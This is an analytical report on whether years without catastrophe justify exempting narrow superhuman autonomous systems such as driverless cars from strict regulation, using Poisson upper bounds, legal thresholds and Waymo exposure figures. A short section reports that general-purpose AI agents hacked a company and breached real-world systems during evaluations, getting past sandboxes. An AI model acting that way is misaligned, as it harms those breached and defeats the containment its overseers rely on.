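# What the short, catastrophe-free record of narrow superhuman autonomous systems can show

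## The argument from a clean record and the ideas needed to test it

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as driving a car, trading shares or playing chess. Some narrow systems are autonomous, meaning they act in the world without a person approving each action. Some are superhuman, meaning they are measurably better than skilled people at their task. A driverless taxi that crashes less often than good human drivers would have all three properties.

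Systems of this kind invite an argument about regulation, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Narrow superhuman autonomous systems have operated in the real world for years.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. A class of systems that has operated for years without a catastrophe has a catastrophe rate low enough to accept.
4. Regulators may therefore exempt the class from strict control.

A catastrophe here means an event above a severity threshold fixed before anyone starts counting (choosing the threshold and deciding which systems belong in the class are harder than they look). The first two premises are historical claims. The third is statistical, and the argument depends on it most. Its phrase "for years" covers both ten years of running one machine and ten years of running a hundred thousand, which are very different amounts of evidence.

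There is also a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. Driverless cars built up their record under regulation, so the record is evidence about regulated driverless cars. Anyone who uses it to justify lifting the regulation must also assume that the regulation was not what kept the record clean.

The argument has no particular author. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents a similar one in a thought experiment in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a future public that watches self-driving vehicles crash less, and military robots hit fewer bystanders, as their software improves. The public concludes "The smarter the AI, the safer it is" and applies this lesson to a general machine intelligence, with fatal results. Bostrom describes this inference in order to reject it. Unlike the record discussed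 here, his imagined record includes accidents (a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, a drone fires at civilians), and his public reasons from a falling trend rather than from the absence of catastrophes. The mistake in his story is to apply a lesson about narrow systems to a general one, which may behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong. The argument from a clean record concerns only narrow systems, so it could be sound even if everything Bostrom says about general systems is right.

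### What Aguirre says about systems with two of three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is a prominent but easily misread source for the idea that narrow systems deserve lighter treatment. Aguirre argues that governments should prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that have all three to a high degree.

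An appendix to the essay defines "high" for each property. A system has high autonomy if it can take many-step or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight; the examples include autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots. A system has high generality if it has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do and can learn significantly new tasks; autonomous vehicles are listed as a non-example. A system has high intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. Any narrow superhuman autonomous system, such as a driverless car that outdrives experts, is therefore high in autonomy and intelligence but not in generality.

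Aguirre does not call such systems safe. The systems he considers least problematic are an auction-bidding bot (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor capable) and the Go program AlphaGo (capable, but narrow and very controllable). He writes that systems combining two of these properties have "higher risk and will require major efforts to manage". He adds that being a tool does not make something inherently safe, and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

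His proposed risk tiers follow the same logic. In the table, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case with national approval, depending on risk and use |
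| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits, with national approval |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Prior approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus specifications such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds a cap on computation | Prohibition until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same prohibition |

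So a superhuman driverless car would be in RT-2, and its maker would have to register it, argue that it is safe and let outsiders inspect it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, recommends tiers based on the same triad and compares them to the five-tier US classification of drugs.

The leniency in Aguirre's scheme mostly concerns liability, or who pays after something goes wrong. He wants developers of systems strong in all three properties to face strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone proves fault, and joint and several liability, which lets any responsible party be made to pay for all of the harm. Developers would return to ordinary fault-based liability if they qualified for a "safe harbor". They could do so by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive, that it comes with a guarantee of safety, security and control,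 or that it uses no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

A driverless car would keep the significant regulation it already has and be exempt only from the enhanced liability. Aguirre expects the safe harbors to turn into relatively lighter regulation later, which is the closest he comes to the conclusion of the clean-record argument. But the listed grounds for exemption do not include years without a disaster. The safe harbor based on computation requires only credible estimates, and for the others an agency or an accredited auditor must approve the developer's safety case. He also thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is both narrow and passive.

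He treats narrow systems as more manageable because of how they work. A chess program may find moves that no person could predict, but it will generally do nothing except play chess, so its scope and behavior are predictable even where its results are not. This is a decent argument, and it doesn't depend on the record. But a narrow scope limits the kind of harm a system can do more than the amount, since a fleet of cars can do a great deal of damage just by driving.

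Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of one of the essay's chapters, sets a demanding standard for autonomous systems: "A guarantee should be a number characterizing the probability of something happening", together with a reason to believe the number. An operating record can meet part of this standard because it yields a number by a known method, and anyone can check the method's assumptions.

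Superhuman average performance cannot rule out catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a system can have excellent averages despite a handful of extreme errors. A car might have half as many ordinary collisions as a human driver and still carry a rare fault that would send thousands of cars through red lights on the same morning, and its collision statistics would look excellent until then. The same paper argues that the evidence for a safety claim should become more stringent as the outcome it rules out becomes more severe. On that principle, a record long enough to establish whether driverless taxis have more minor collisions than human drivers may be far too short to establish whether they will ever cause a catastrophe.

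### Rate, exposure and the chance of seeing nothing

Suppose a company has installed 100 identical autonomous devices, has run them for one year and has had no catastrophe. (The example is invented, and its figures are arithmetic, not measurements of any real fleet.)

The *exposure* is the amount of operation during which a catastrophe could have happened and someone would have recorded it. One device running for one year, or 8,766 hours, contributes one *system-year*. The exposure here is 100 system-years, or 876,600 hours. Ten devices running for ten years would give the same total. The *rate* is the average number of catastrophes per unit of exposure. Nobody knows the true rate, so the task is to find which values are consistent with having seen no catastrophes.

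Let *r* be the true rate, in catastrophes per system-year, and *T* the exposure, in system-years. Their product *rT* is the average number of catastrophes to expect. If *r* is 0.01 (one catastrophe per 100 system-years) and *T* is 100, then *rT* is 1. Because this is an average, some fleets with this rate and exposure would suffer two or three catastrophes and others none.

To find how often the count is zero, cut the exposure into *n* equal slices, each so short that it can hold at most one event. The chance of an event in any slice is *rT/n*, and the chance of no event is 1 − *rT/n*. If the slices are independent of each other, the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − *rT/n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. With *rT* = 1 and 100 slices this is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 0.366. As the slices get thinner the answer settles on 0.368, which is the value of a simple formula:

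P(no events) = exp(−*rT*)

Here P is probability, and exp(−*rT*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*rT*. The formula is the zero-event case of the Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many events occur when they happen independently at a constant rate. So in this example, a device type that causes a catastrophe every 100 system-years on average would still have a clean record 37% of the time.

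The complement, 1 − exp(−*rT*), is the *statistical power* of the record: the probability that it would have shown at least one catastrophe if the true rate were *r*. For 100 system-years:

| True rate | Expected catastrophes | Chance of a clean record | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 system-years | 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

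The record is strong evidence against the rate in the first row but very weak evidence against the rates in the last two, because devices with those rates would still have produced a clean year at least nine times in ten. Whether the company's record is reassuring therefore depends on which rate would be unacceptable, which can't be determined from the record.

The *95% upper bound*, found from the same formula, is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time. Ladbury (2007), writing about tests of electronics for errors caused by radiation, gives the corresponding number of expected events as 2.9957. Dividing by 100 system-years gives a bound of about 0.03 per system-year, or one catastrophe every 33 system-years. (Dividing 3 by the exposure is a shortcut called the "rule of three".) The standards organization ASTM (2009) publishes a standard practice for setting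 upper bounds when a sample contains no events, including when the sample is a period of time.

The bound is an upper limit on the catastrophe rate, not an estimate of it. The clean year does not rule out rates as high as about one catastrophe every 33 system-years, but it fits better with lower rates, including zero. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, we would also have to judge which rates were plausible before seeing the record.

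Still, 100 system-years can support only a weak conclusion. If the company deployed 10,000 of the devices, a rate at the upper bound would mean about 300 catastrophes a year. Aviation design practice aims at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes as a target for the assurance argument rather than a measured achievement. Getting a 95% upper bound that low from a clean record alone would take about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 system-years, about 3,400 times the exposure in the example.

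All of this assumes that the system-year is the right unit, which may not be true for software. If the 100 devices run the same program, a single bad update could make them fail together. For that kind of failure, the record covers only one *fleet-year*, meaning one year of operation by a whole fleet on shared software, whatever its size. The upper bound becomes 3 catastrophes per fleet-year, which rules out almost none of the failure rates people were worried about. If the same 100 system-years had come from ten devices running for ten years, the record would cover ten fleet-years and the bound would be ten times lower.

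A regulator considering whether to exempt a whole class of narrow systems must ask whether the *next* kind will be safe. For that question the unit changes again, to the *deployment*, meaning one distinct system type put into real use by one operator. The company has one deployment. If some unknown share of system types eventually goes catastrophically wrong, a single success rules out, at the 95% level, only shares above 95% (arithmetic). Adding more identical devices would not improve that figure.

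Testing the argument from a clean record takes five steps, in order. The first is to define what counts as a catastrophe and which systems belong to the class before looking at the record, because a threshold chosen afterwards can always be set just above the worst event so far. The second is to count the exposure in each relevant unit and calculate the upper bound it supports. The third is to check the record's power, meaning how likely it would be to include a catastrophe if the true rate were unacceptable. The fourth is to add prior knowledge, since people already know something about driverless cars and trading programs. The last is to correct for the ways in which real records depart from the formula: units share software, rates change with every update, and some catastrophes or near-catastrophes go unrecorded.

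## Deciding which events and which systems count

Suppose a class of systems has had five serious accidents, which killed 1, 3, 8, 22 and 48 people. The class has had two catastrophes if a catastrophe means more than 20 deaths, but none if it means more than 50. If they see the list before choosing a threshold, an advocate can set it just above the worst accident and a critic can set it just below.

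Choosing the threshold after seeing the events invalidates the statistics, because the formula for the chance of a clean record, exp(−*rT*), assumes a fixed threshold. If the threshold rises with the worst accident, for example to "more than 500" deaths after an accident that killed 500 people, the record is always clean whatever the true rate is, so its statistical power is zero.

Nobody in 2026 can choose a threshold without knowing about past accidents, since many involving cars, trading programs and weapons are public. A decent substitute is to use a threshold that someone else chose for another purpose.

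### Thresholds in frontier AI laws and company policies

Recent laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) contain such numbers. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The full text is in AGORA's collection of AI governance documents, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

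The July 2025 draft set a higher threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, counted across "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). An incident with 70 dead or seriously injured would meet the enacted law's threshold but not the draft's.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law shares California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois has since adopted a virtually identical definition.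 The AI company Anthropic has pitched a federal bill with the same two figures as California's law, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. However, a separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets its threshold at 100 or more people.

OpenAI uses two very different thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set this second threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

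| Threshold | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

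An earlier version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Nobody could test a record against that wording, because it is too vague to settle whether an accident that kills 12 people qualifies. The current figures may also change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

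The rest of this report mainly uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Several legislatures settled on these figures while writing rules for general-purpose models, so they had no reason to fit them to the record of driverless cars or insulin pumps. OpenAI's higher threshold would be a poor choice here because few narrow systems could kill thousands of people in one incident. Most would have clean records however badly their makers had built them.

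The lower threshold, one tenth of the main one, is more than five people killed or seriously injured, or more than $100 million lost. Dividing by ten is arbitrary, but using a mechanical rule leaves little room to set the threshold so that it excludes a particular accident. A second threshold is useful because smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so if something is wrong with a class of systems, the signs will probably appear at the lower threshold first.

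### What makes a single event

California's figures transfer to narrow systems, but the scope of its law does not. SB 53 covers only models that have general-purpose design and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. It also counts only harm that arises in one of three ways:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
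- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

If a bad update caused a fleet of driverless taxis to kill 200 people, the law would probably not apply, because driving software is not a frontier model and a driving error is not one of these three things. For narrow systems, we therefore have to count the harm however the system causes it.

"Single incident" also needs a rule when thousands of units run the same program. In the earlier example of cars running red lights together, perhaps no individual crash would hurt more than 50 people. It seems sensible to count harm with one cause, occurring at about the same time, as one event however many units are involved. Slow harm is more difficult to classify. A dosing fault that seriously injured two insulin users a week would injure about 100 people in a year. California's draft wording, which includes "course of conduct", might cover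 this, but the enacted wording might not. I don't see a clean way to decide such cases in general, so the fair approach is to list them as disputed events and calculate the result both with and without them.

Financial losses raise a different problem, because one trader's loss can be another's gain. Here a realized loss counts in full, even if the operator bore it or somebody else profited. A fall in market prices that reverses within minutes does not count by itself, but the losses of anyone who sold at the bottom do.

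Some deaths from weapons are intended, so the count includes only people the operator did not mean to hit, such as the passengers of an airliner that a defense system mistakes for a missile. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. This report does not apply that exclusion, because it would remove many of the possible accidents involving US military systems.

### Four tests for including a system

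A system belongs in the class if it passes all of these tests:

1. It is narrow, and would need retraining to do other tasks.
2. It is autonomous in the mode whose hours are being counted.
3. It is superhuman on evidence, so somebody must actually have compared it with skilled people.
4. It has the physical or financial means to cause an event above the threshold.

The first three resemble the properties in Aguirre's scheme, except that narrowness replaces generality. The need for retraining comes from Aguirre, who gives chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as examples of narrow AI. He also argues that language models are general, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities, and warns against calling them narrow just because their training consists of predicting words. The test should therefore be what the finished system can do.

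Some cases will still be borderline. Aguirre classes MuZero, a DeepMind program known for playing games, as general-purpose, but others might reasonably call it narrow. MuZero's classification matters little, since it can't cause a catastrophe by playing games. A similar dispute over software that runs a chemical plant would matter a lot, and the people counting would have to resolve it first.

Autonomy is a matter of degree, as Aguirre says, and it can change when a system switches modes. An air-defense battery may need an officer's approval for every shot in one mode and fire by itself in another, so only its time in the second mode qualifies. A system that acts unless a supervisor stops it also qualifies, but its supervised hours are weaker evidence about how it would behave alone, because the supervisor may have prevented an accident. Those hours should be counted separately.

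The third test has a circularity problem because the evidence that a driverless car outperforms people comes largely from its operating record, which is also the record under examination. If a catastrophe could retroactively cancel a system's superhuman status, no superhuman system would ever have a catastrophe on its record. The comparison with people should use ordinary outcomes, such as routine crashes, from a period before any catastrophe. A system that passes should still count after a later catastrophe, because that wouldn't show that the comparison of averages was wrong.

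### Why the ability to cause harm matters

A chess engine can run for centuries of computer time without a catastrophe because it has no opportunity to cause one. Adding its hours to the record lowers the upper bound on the catastrophe rate, even though no system has become safer.

In an invented example, driverless cars have run for 1,000 system-years and chess engines for 999,000, with no catastrophe in either. From the cars alone, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is about 3/1,000 per system-year, or one every 333 system-years. Pooling the two records lowers the bound a thousandfold, to about 3/1,000,000, or one every 333,000 system-years, without adding any evidence about cars.

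How much harm a system can do depends on the size of its deployment as well as the type of product. A single insulin pump can't reach either threshold because it treats only one patient, but a faulty dosing program could if enough people wore pumps that ran it. A trading program with an enforced loss limit of $10 million can't reach either threshold, though the same program could if it had access to several billion dollars. A program that could lose at most $300 million can reach the lower threshold but not the main one, at least through direct losses, so its hours should count only toward the lower one.

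The table applies the tests to seven kinds of system. The entries describe typical versions, and a particular product could come out differently.

| System | Narrow? | Autonomous? | Superhuman on evidence? | Able to cause the event? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, but only on the board | Yes | No | Exclude |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | No, people decide what to do with its output | Yes, compared with unaided prediction | Not directly | Exclude |
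| Driverless car | Yes | Yes, with nobody at the wheel | Yes, if it crashes less than comparable human drivers | Yes, mainly as a fleet with shared software | Include |
| Trading algorithm | Yes | Yes, if it places its own orders | Clear for speed, less clear for judgment | Yes, if its loss limits are high enough | Provisional |
| Insulin pump with automatic dosing | Yes | Partly, since many users still enter their meals | Depends on trials against skilled self-dosing | Only as a fleet | Provisional |
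| Air-defense system in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Clear for reaction time, less clear for identifying targets | Yes, one airliner can carry more than 50 people | Provisional |
| General-purpose AI agent | No | Yes | At some tasks | Yes | Exclude |

Driverless cars are the only type of system included without reservation, and each fleet must still meet the condition on crash rates. The class is therefore considerably smaller than the phrase "narrow superhuman autonomous systems" might suggest. For the provisional systems, the best approach is to do the calculation once with them and once without, including or excluding their accidents and operating hours together.

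### The intrusions of 2026

General-purpose agents caused several security incidents in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal.

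These intrusions don't count as events here because the systems behind them fail the first test. If one of these systems caused an intrusion that cost $5 billion, it would be a catastrophe, but it would still belong to the record of a different class. Based on what the companies have disclosed, the intrusions also fall below the main threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the leading laboratories' recent incident reports.

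The same rule excludes from the exposure the hours that general-purpose agents run without incident. Companies run these agents on a very large scale, but an advocate of narrow systems who adds those hours to the clean record also has to count the agents' failures.

The incidents give good reason to think that a general-purpose model does not become narrow when its operator gives it a single job. The models were in tests that were supposed to confine them, yet they got past safeguards and sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) and reached systems outside. Limiting their assignment did not limit what they could do. A language model told only to trade bonds therefore fails the first test.

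### Removing a system because it failed

Even with a fixed threshold, an advocate can produce a clean record by changing which systems count. Suppose ten companies each run a different system for 100 system-years, and one of the systems causes a catastrophe. The full record is one catastrophe in 1,000 system-years. If the advocate decides that the failed system was not autonomous because a technician was watching a screen, the record becomes zero in 900. The other nine systems may also have had technicians, but nobody had a reason to check because those systems hadn't failed.

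The four tests leave plenty of room to exclude a system after it fails. After a crash, someone can argue that the car wasn't autonomous because a remote assistant had advised it. After a mass overdose, someone can blame the patients for entering their meals wrongly, or call the dosing program too crude to be superhuman. Some of these objections may be right, but it is a mistake to raise them only against systems that have failed while similar systems with uneventful histories stay in the record and add to the exposure.

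Critics can make the same error in reverse, choosing which systems to count based on outcomes. They do this if they count the Hugging Face intrusion against narrow systems but leave out the many hours in which general-purpose agents did nothing similar.

The remedy is to decide, before looking at each system's history, whether it would count against the class if that system killed 60 people tomorrow. If it wouldn't, the system's operating hours can't count in the class's favor. For example, anyone who would blame the crew if an air-defense battery in automatic mode shot down an airliner should leave out all the years in which such batteries hit no wrong targets.

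## Counting the exposure of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured systems in the class because one operator publishes both its crashes and its miles. That operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The true total is somewhat higher, because the reported figure covers only those five areas and Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

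Most of this driving is recent. Waymo completed its first million driverless miles in January 2023 and reached 100 million about two and a half years later, according to Ashraf's *Alphabet’s Robotaxi Unit Waymo Announces Covering 100M Driverless Miles*. The total was 127 million through September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 170.7 million through December 2025 (Chowdhry, *Waymo*, 2026), and more than 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). More than half of the miles were therefore driven in the roughly nine months after Waymo reached 100 million.

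In October 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Waymo had passed 300 million miles, according to a Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). The calculations below use the earlier, more precise figure of 271.3 million because Waymo has published crash comparisons for those miles.

Waymo counts the mileage itself. US operators have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In that article, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization that auto insurers fund, summarizes its own study.

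Waymo's filings with California's regulator provide a partial check on the mileage it publishes. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from those filings that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second. That implies about 28 million miles in the second quarter, or 55% of the roughly 51 million that Waymo added to its total in those months. California's share of Waymo's all-time total also works out to 55%. Both sets of figures come from Waymo, but a company has more to lose by misleading a regulator than by exaggerating on its website.

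### Whether the cars outperform people

A fleet belongs in the class only if somebody has compared it with human drivers and found it better. Waymo publishes three main comparisons, which include every qualifying crash regardless of fault. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages and crash differences.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
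|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 1,024 |

The 95% reduction in the first row is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even at 8.8, the reduction would be about 85% (calculated by treating the human benchmark as exact). Waymo also needs a police report before it classifies an injury as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time. If three serious cases were missed this way, the count would double and the reduction would fall to about 90%.

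Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because human crash rates vary a lot within a city, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a crash involving a Waymo car usually involves only one Waymo car.

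For crashes with any injury, the researchers also raise the human rate, because people don't report an estimated 32% of these crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82% lower (own calculation). The other two benchmarks aren't corrected for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

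The bigger problem is that the benchmark represents average drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, while "superhuman" here means better than *skilled* people. Waymo says the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers are not readily available. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which was under peer review when Waymo described it. In that study, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving newer cars. The second comparison accounts for the age of the cars, but its human benchmark still includes bad drivers.

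Still, the margin is wide. Waymo's three crashes are clear evidence that its cars do better than any group of skilled drivers whose serious-crash rate is at least about 15% of the average (arithmetic). It seems reasonable to say that Waymo passes the test, at least on city streets without snow, because its comparisons include hardly any evidence about snow and none about freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

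Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo says the current figures use the same methods. Peer reviewers have therefore examined the methods, but they have seen data from only about a fifth of the current miles.

The IIHS study is a useful outside check, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage. Researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that an ordinary person would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

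Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers (IIHS) |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a relatively small sample |

San Francisco is the odd result because Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest of the five cities. The two studies cover different periods, and IIHS also included crashes that only damaged property. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), California police data systematically miss many of those crashes, which would make human drivers there look better than they are. But Los Angeles is also in California, so this can't be the whole explanation. The advantage is less certain for minor crashes than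 for injury crashes, where the studies agree closely (IIHS found 81% fewer and Waymo reports 82% fewer).

The good average results also provide some evidence about catastrophes. There were about three serious-injury crashes in almost six years, too few for a fleet-wide failure to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The lower threshold of more than five people is harder to check, because the federal reports give the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people hurt. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. That is fair for comparing averages, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too, but a catastrophe count should include such crashes. If a driverless car swerved and forced a bus off a bridge, it would have caused the crash even without touching the bus.

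### What remote assistance changes

When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, its software can request information from a remote employee. Hubbard reports that these requests led to 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That works out to about one stop every 200 miles, or every 14 hours of driving at 15 mph.

The cars still count as autonomous because nobody approves each action and the software drives between requests for help. But Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, so the record is evidence about the cars and the remote staff working together. It is much weaker evidence of how the cars would behave if the staff lost their connection, or if a thousand cars needed help in the same minute.

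### Converting miles to vehicle-years

A *vehicle-year* is a system-year for a car, or 8,766 hours of driving. Converting miles to vehicle-years requires an average speed that includes time at traffic lights and in queues.

Waymo doesn't publish this speed, but it can be estimated from the average time and distance of a trip. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) reports that, by the time it was published, riders had spent more than 3.8 million hours on more than 14 million trips that year, or about 16 minutes a trip. The average passenger trip in California was 3.93 miles in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.25 miles in the third, according to Hubbard. Driving 4 miles in 16 minutes means an average of 15 mph.

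The conversion is then:

1. 271.3 million miles ÷ 15 mph = 18.1 million hours
2. 18.1 million hours ÷ 8,766 = about 2,060 vehicle-years

The speed is the weak part of this estimate because it combines national trip times from 2025 with California trip lengths from 2026. At 10 mph the total would be about 3,100 vehicle-years, and at 20 mph about 1,550. Waymo may also count rider hours per passenger, so that two people sharing a car for an hour count as two hours. In that case, the cars spent less time on each trip and drove faster. With 1.5 passengers per car, which Waymo assumes when it estimates avoided emissions, the speed would be about 22 mph and the total about 1,400 vehicle-years.

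As a cross-check, scaling 3.8 million hours from 14 million trips to the 15 million that Waymo completed in 2025 gives about 4.1 million hours with riders. Cars also drive empty, on the way to a pickup or a charger. In California, passengers have been aboard for 45% to 58% of miles, according to Hubbard. If that range held nationally, and empty cars drove at the same speed as occupied ones, the fleet drove for 7.0 to 9.0 million hours in 2025, or 800 to 1,030 vehicle-years.

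An estimate from mileage is similar. Subtracting the 50 million miles in the IIHS study from the 170.7 million at the end of 2025 leaves about 120 million for the year, or roughly 910 vehicle-years at 15 mph. The two methods aren't independent because they use the same trip times, but their agreement suggests that the figures for trips, mileage and empty driving are consistent.

This count leaves out parked cars. Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. Assuming a speed of 15 mph, its second-quarter mileage works out to an average of about 1,550 cars driving at any moment. An advocate could roughly double the exposure, without adding any driving, by counting a calendar year for every car Waymo owned.

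### Counting fleet-years

For failures that hit every car at once, the unit is the fleet-year. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS, and its mileage count begins that September, according to Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). From then until the end of June 2026 is 5.8 fleet-years. (This treats all of Waymo's software versions as one system, which is generous.)

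But the early fleet was too small to fail catastrophically in this way. The first million miles took until January 2023, which at 15 mph means about three cars were driving at a time, on average. Even if all three had crashed at once, they would have been very unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. So those years shouldn't count as exposure, for the same reason a chess engine's hours don't.

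The average rises to about 300 cars between January 2023 and mid-2025, and to about 1,300 over the following year (arithmetic). If each bad crash seriously injures one person, a fault would have to cause a bad crash in about one in six of the 300 cars, or about one in 25 of the 1,300, to pass the main threshold.

There is no obvious point at which the fleet became large enough. Counting from January 2023 gives 3.4 fleet-years through June 2026, and from mid-2025 about one. I put more weight on the shorter periods, because a fault that makes one car in six crash badly is much easier to catch in testing than one that affects one car in 25.

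A single car could still have caused a catastrophe in the earlier years, for example by starting a fire in a crowded tunnel. Vehicle-years are the better measure of exposure to that kind of catastrophe, and the early miles count in full, although there are very few of them.

### Other operators

Tesla has the only other mileage figure worth comparing with Waymo's, but it is hard to use. The company said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla didn't make clear whether this includes miles driven with a human supervisor. Its robotaxi service began in June 2025 with supervisors in the cars, and it started running a few cars without them only in January 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Even if all 10 million miles were driverless, they would add only about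 76 vehicle-years at 15 mph.

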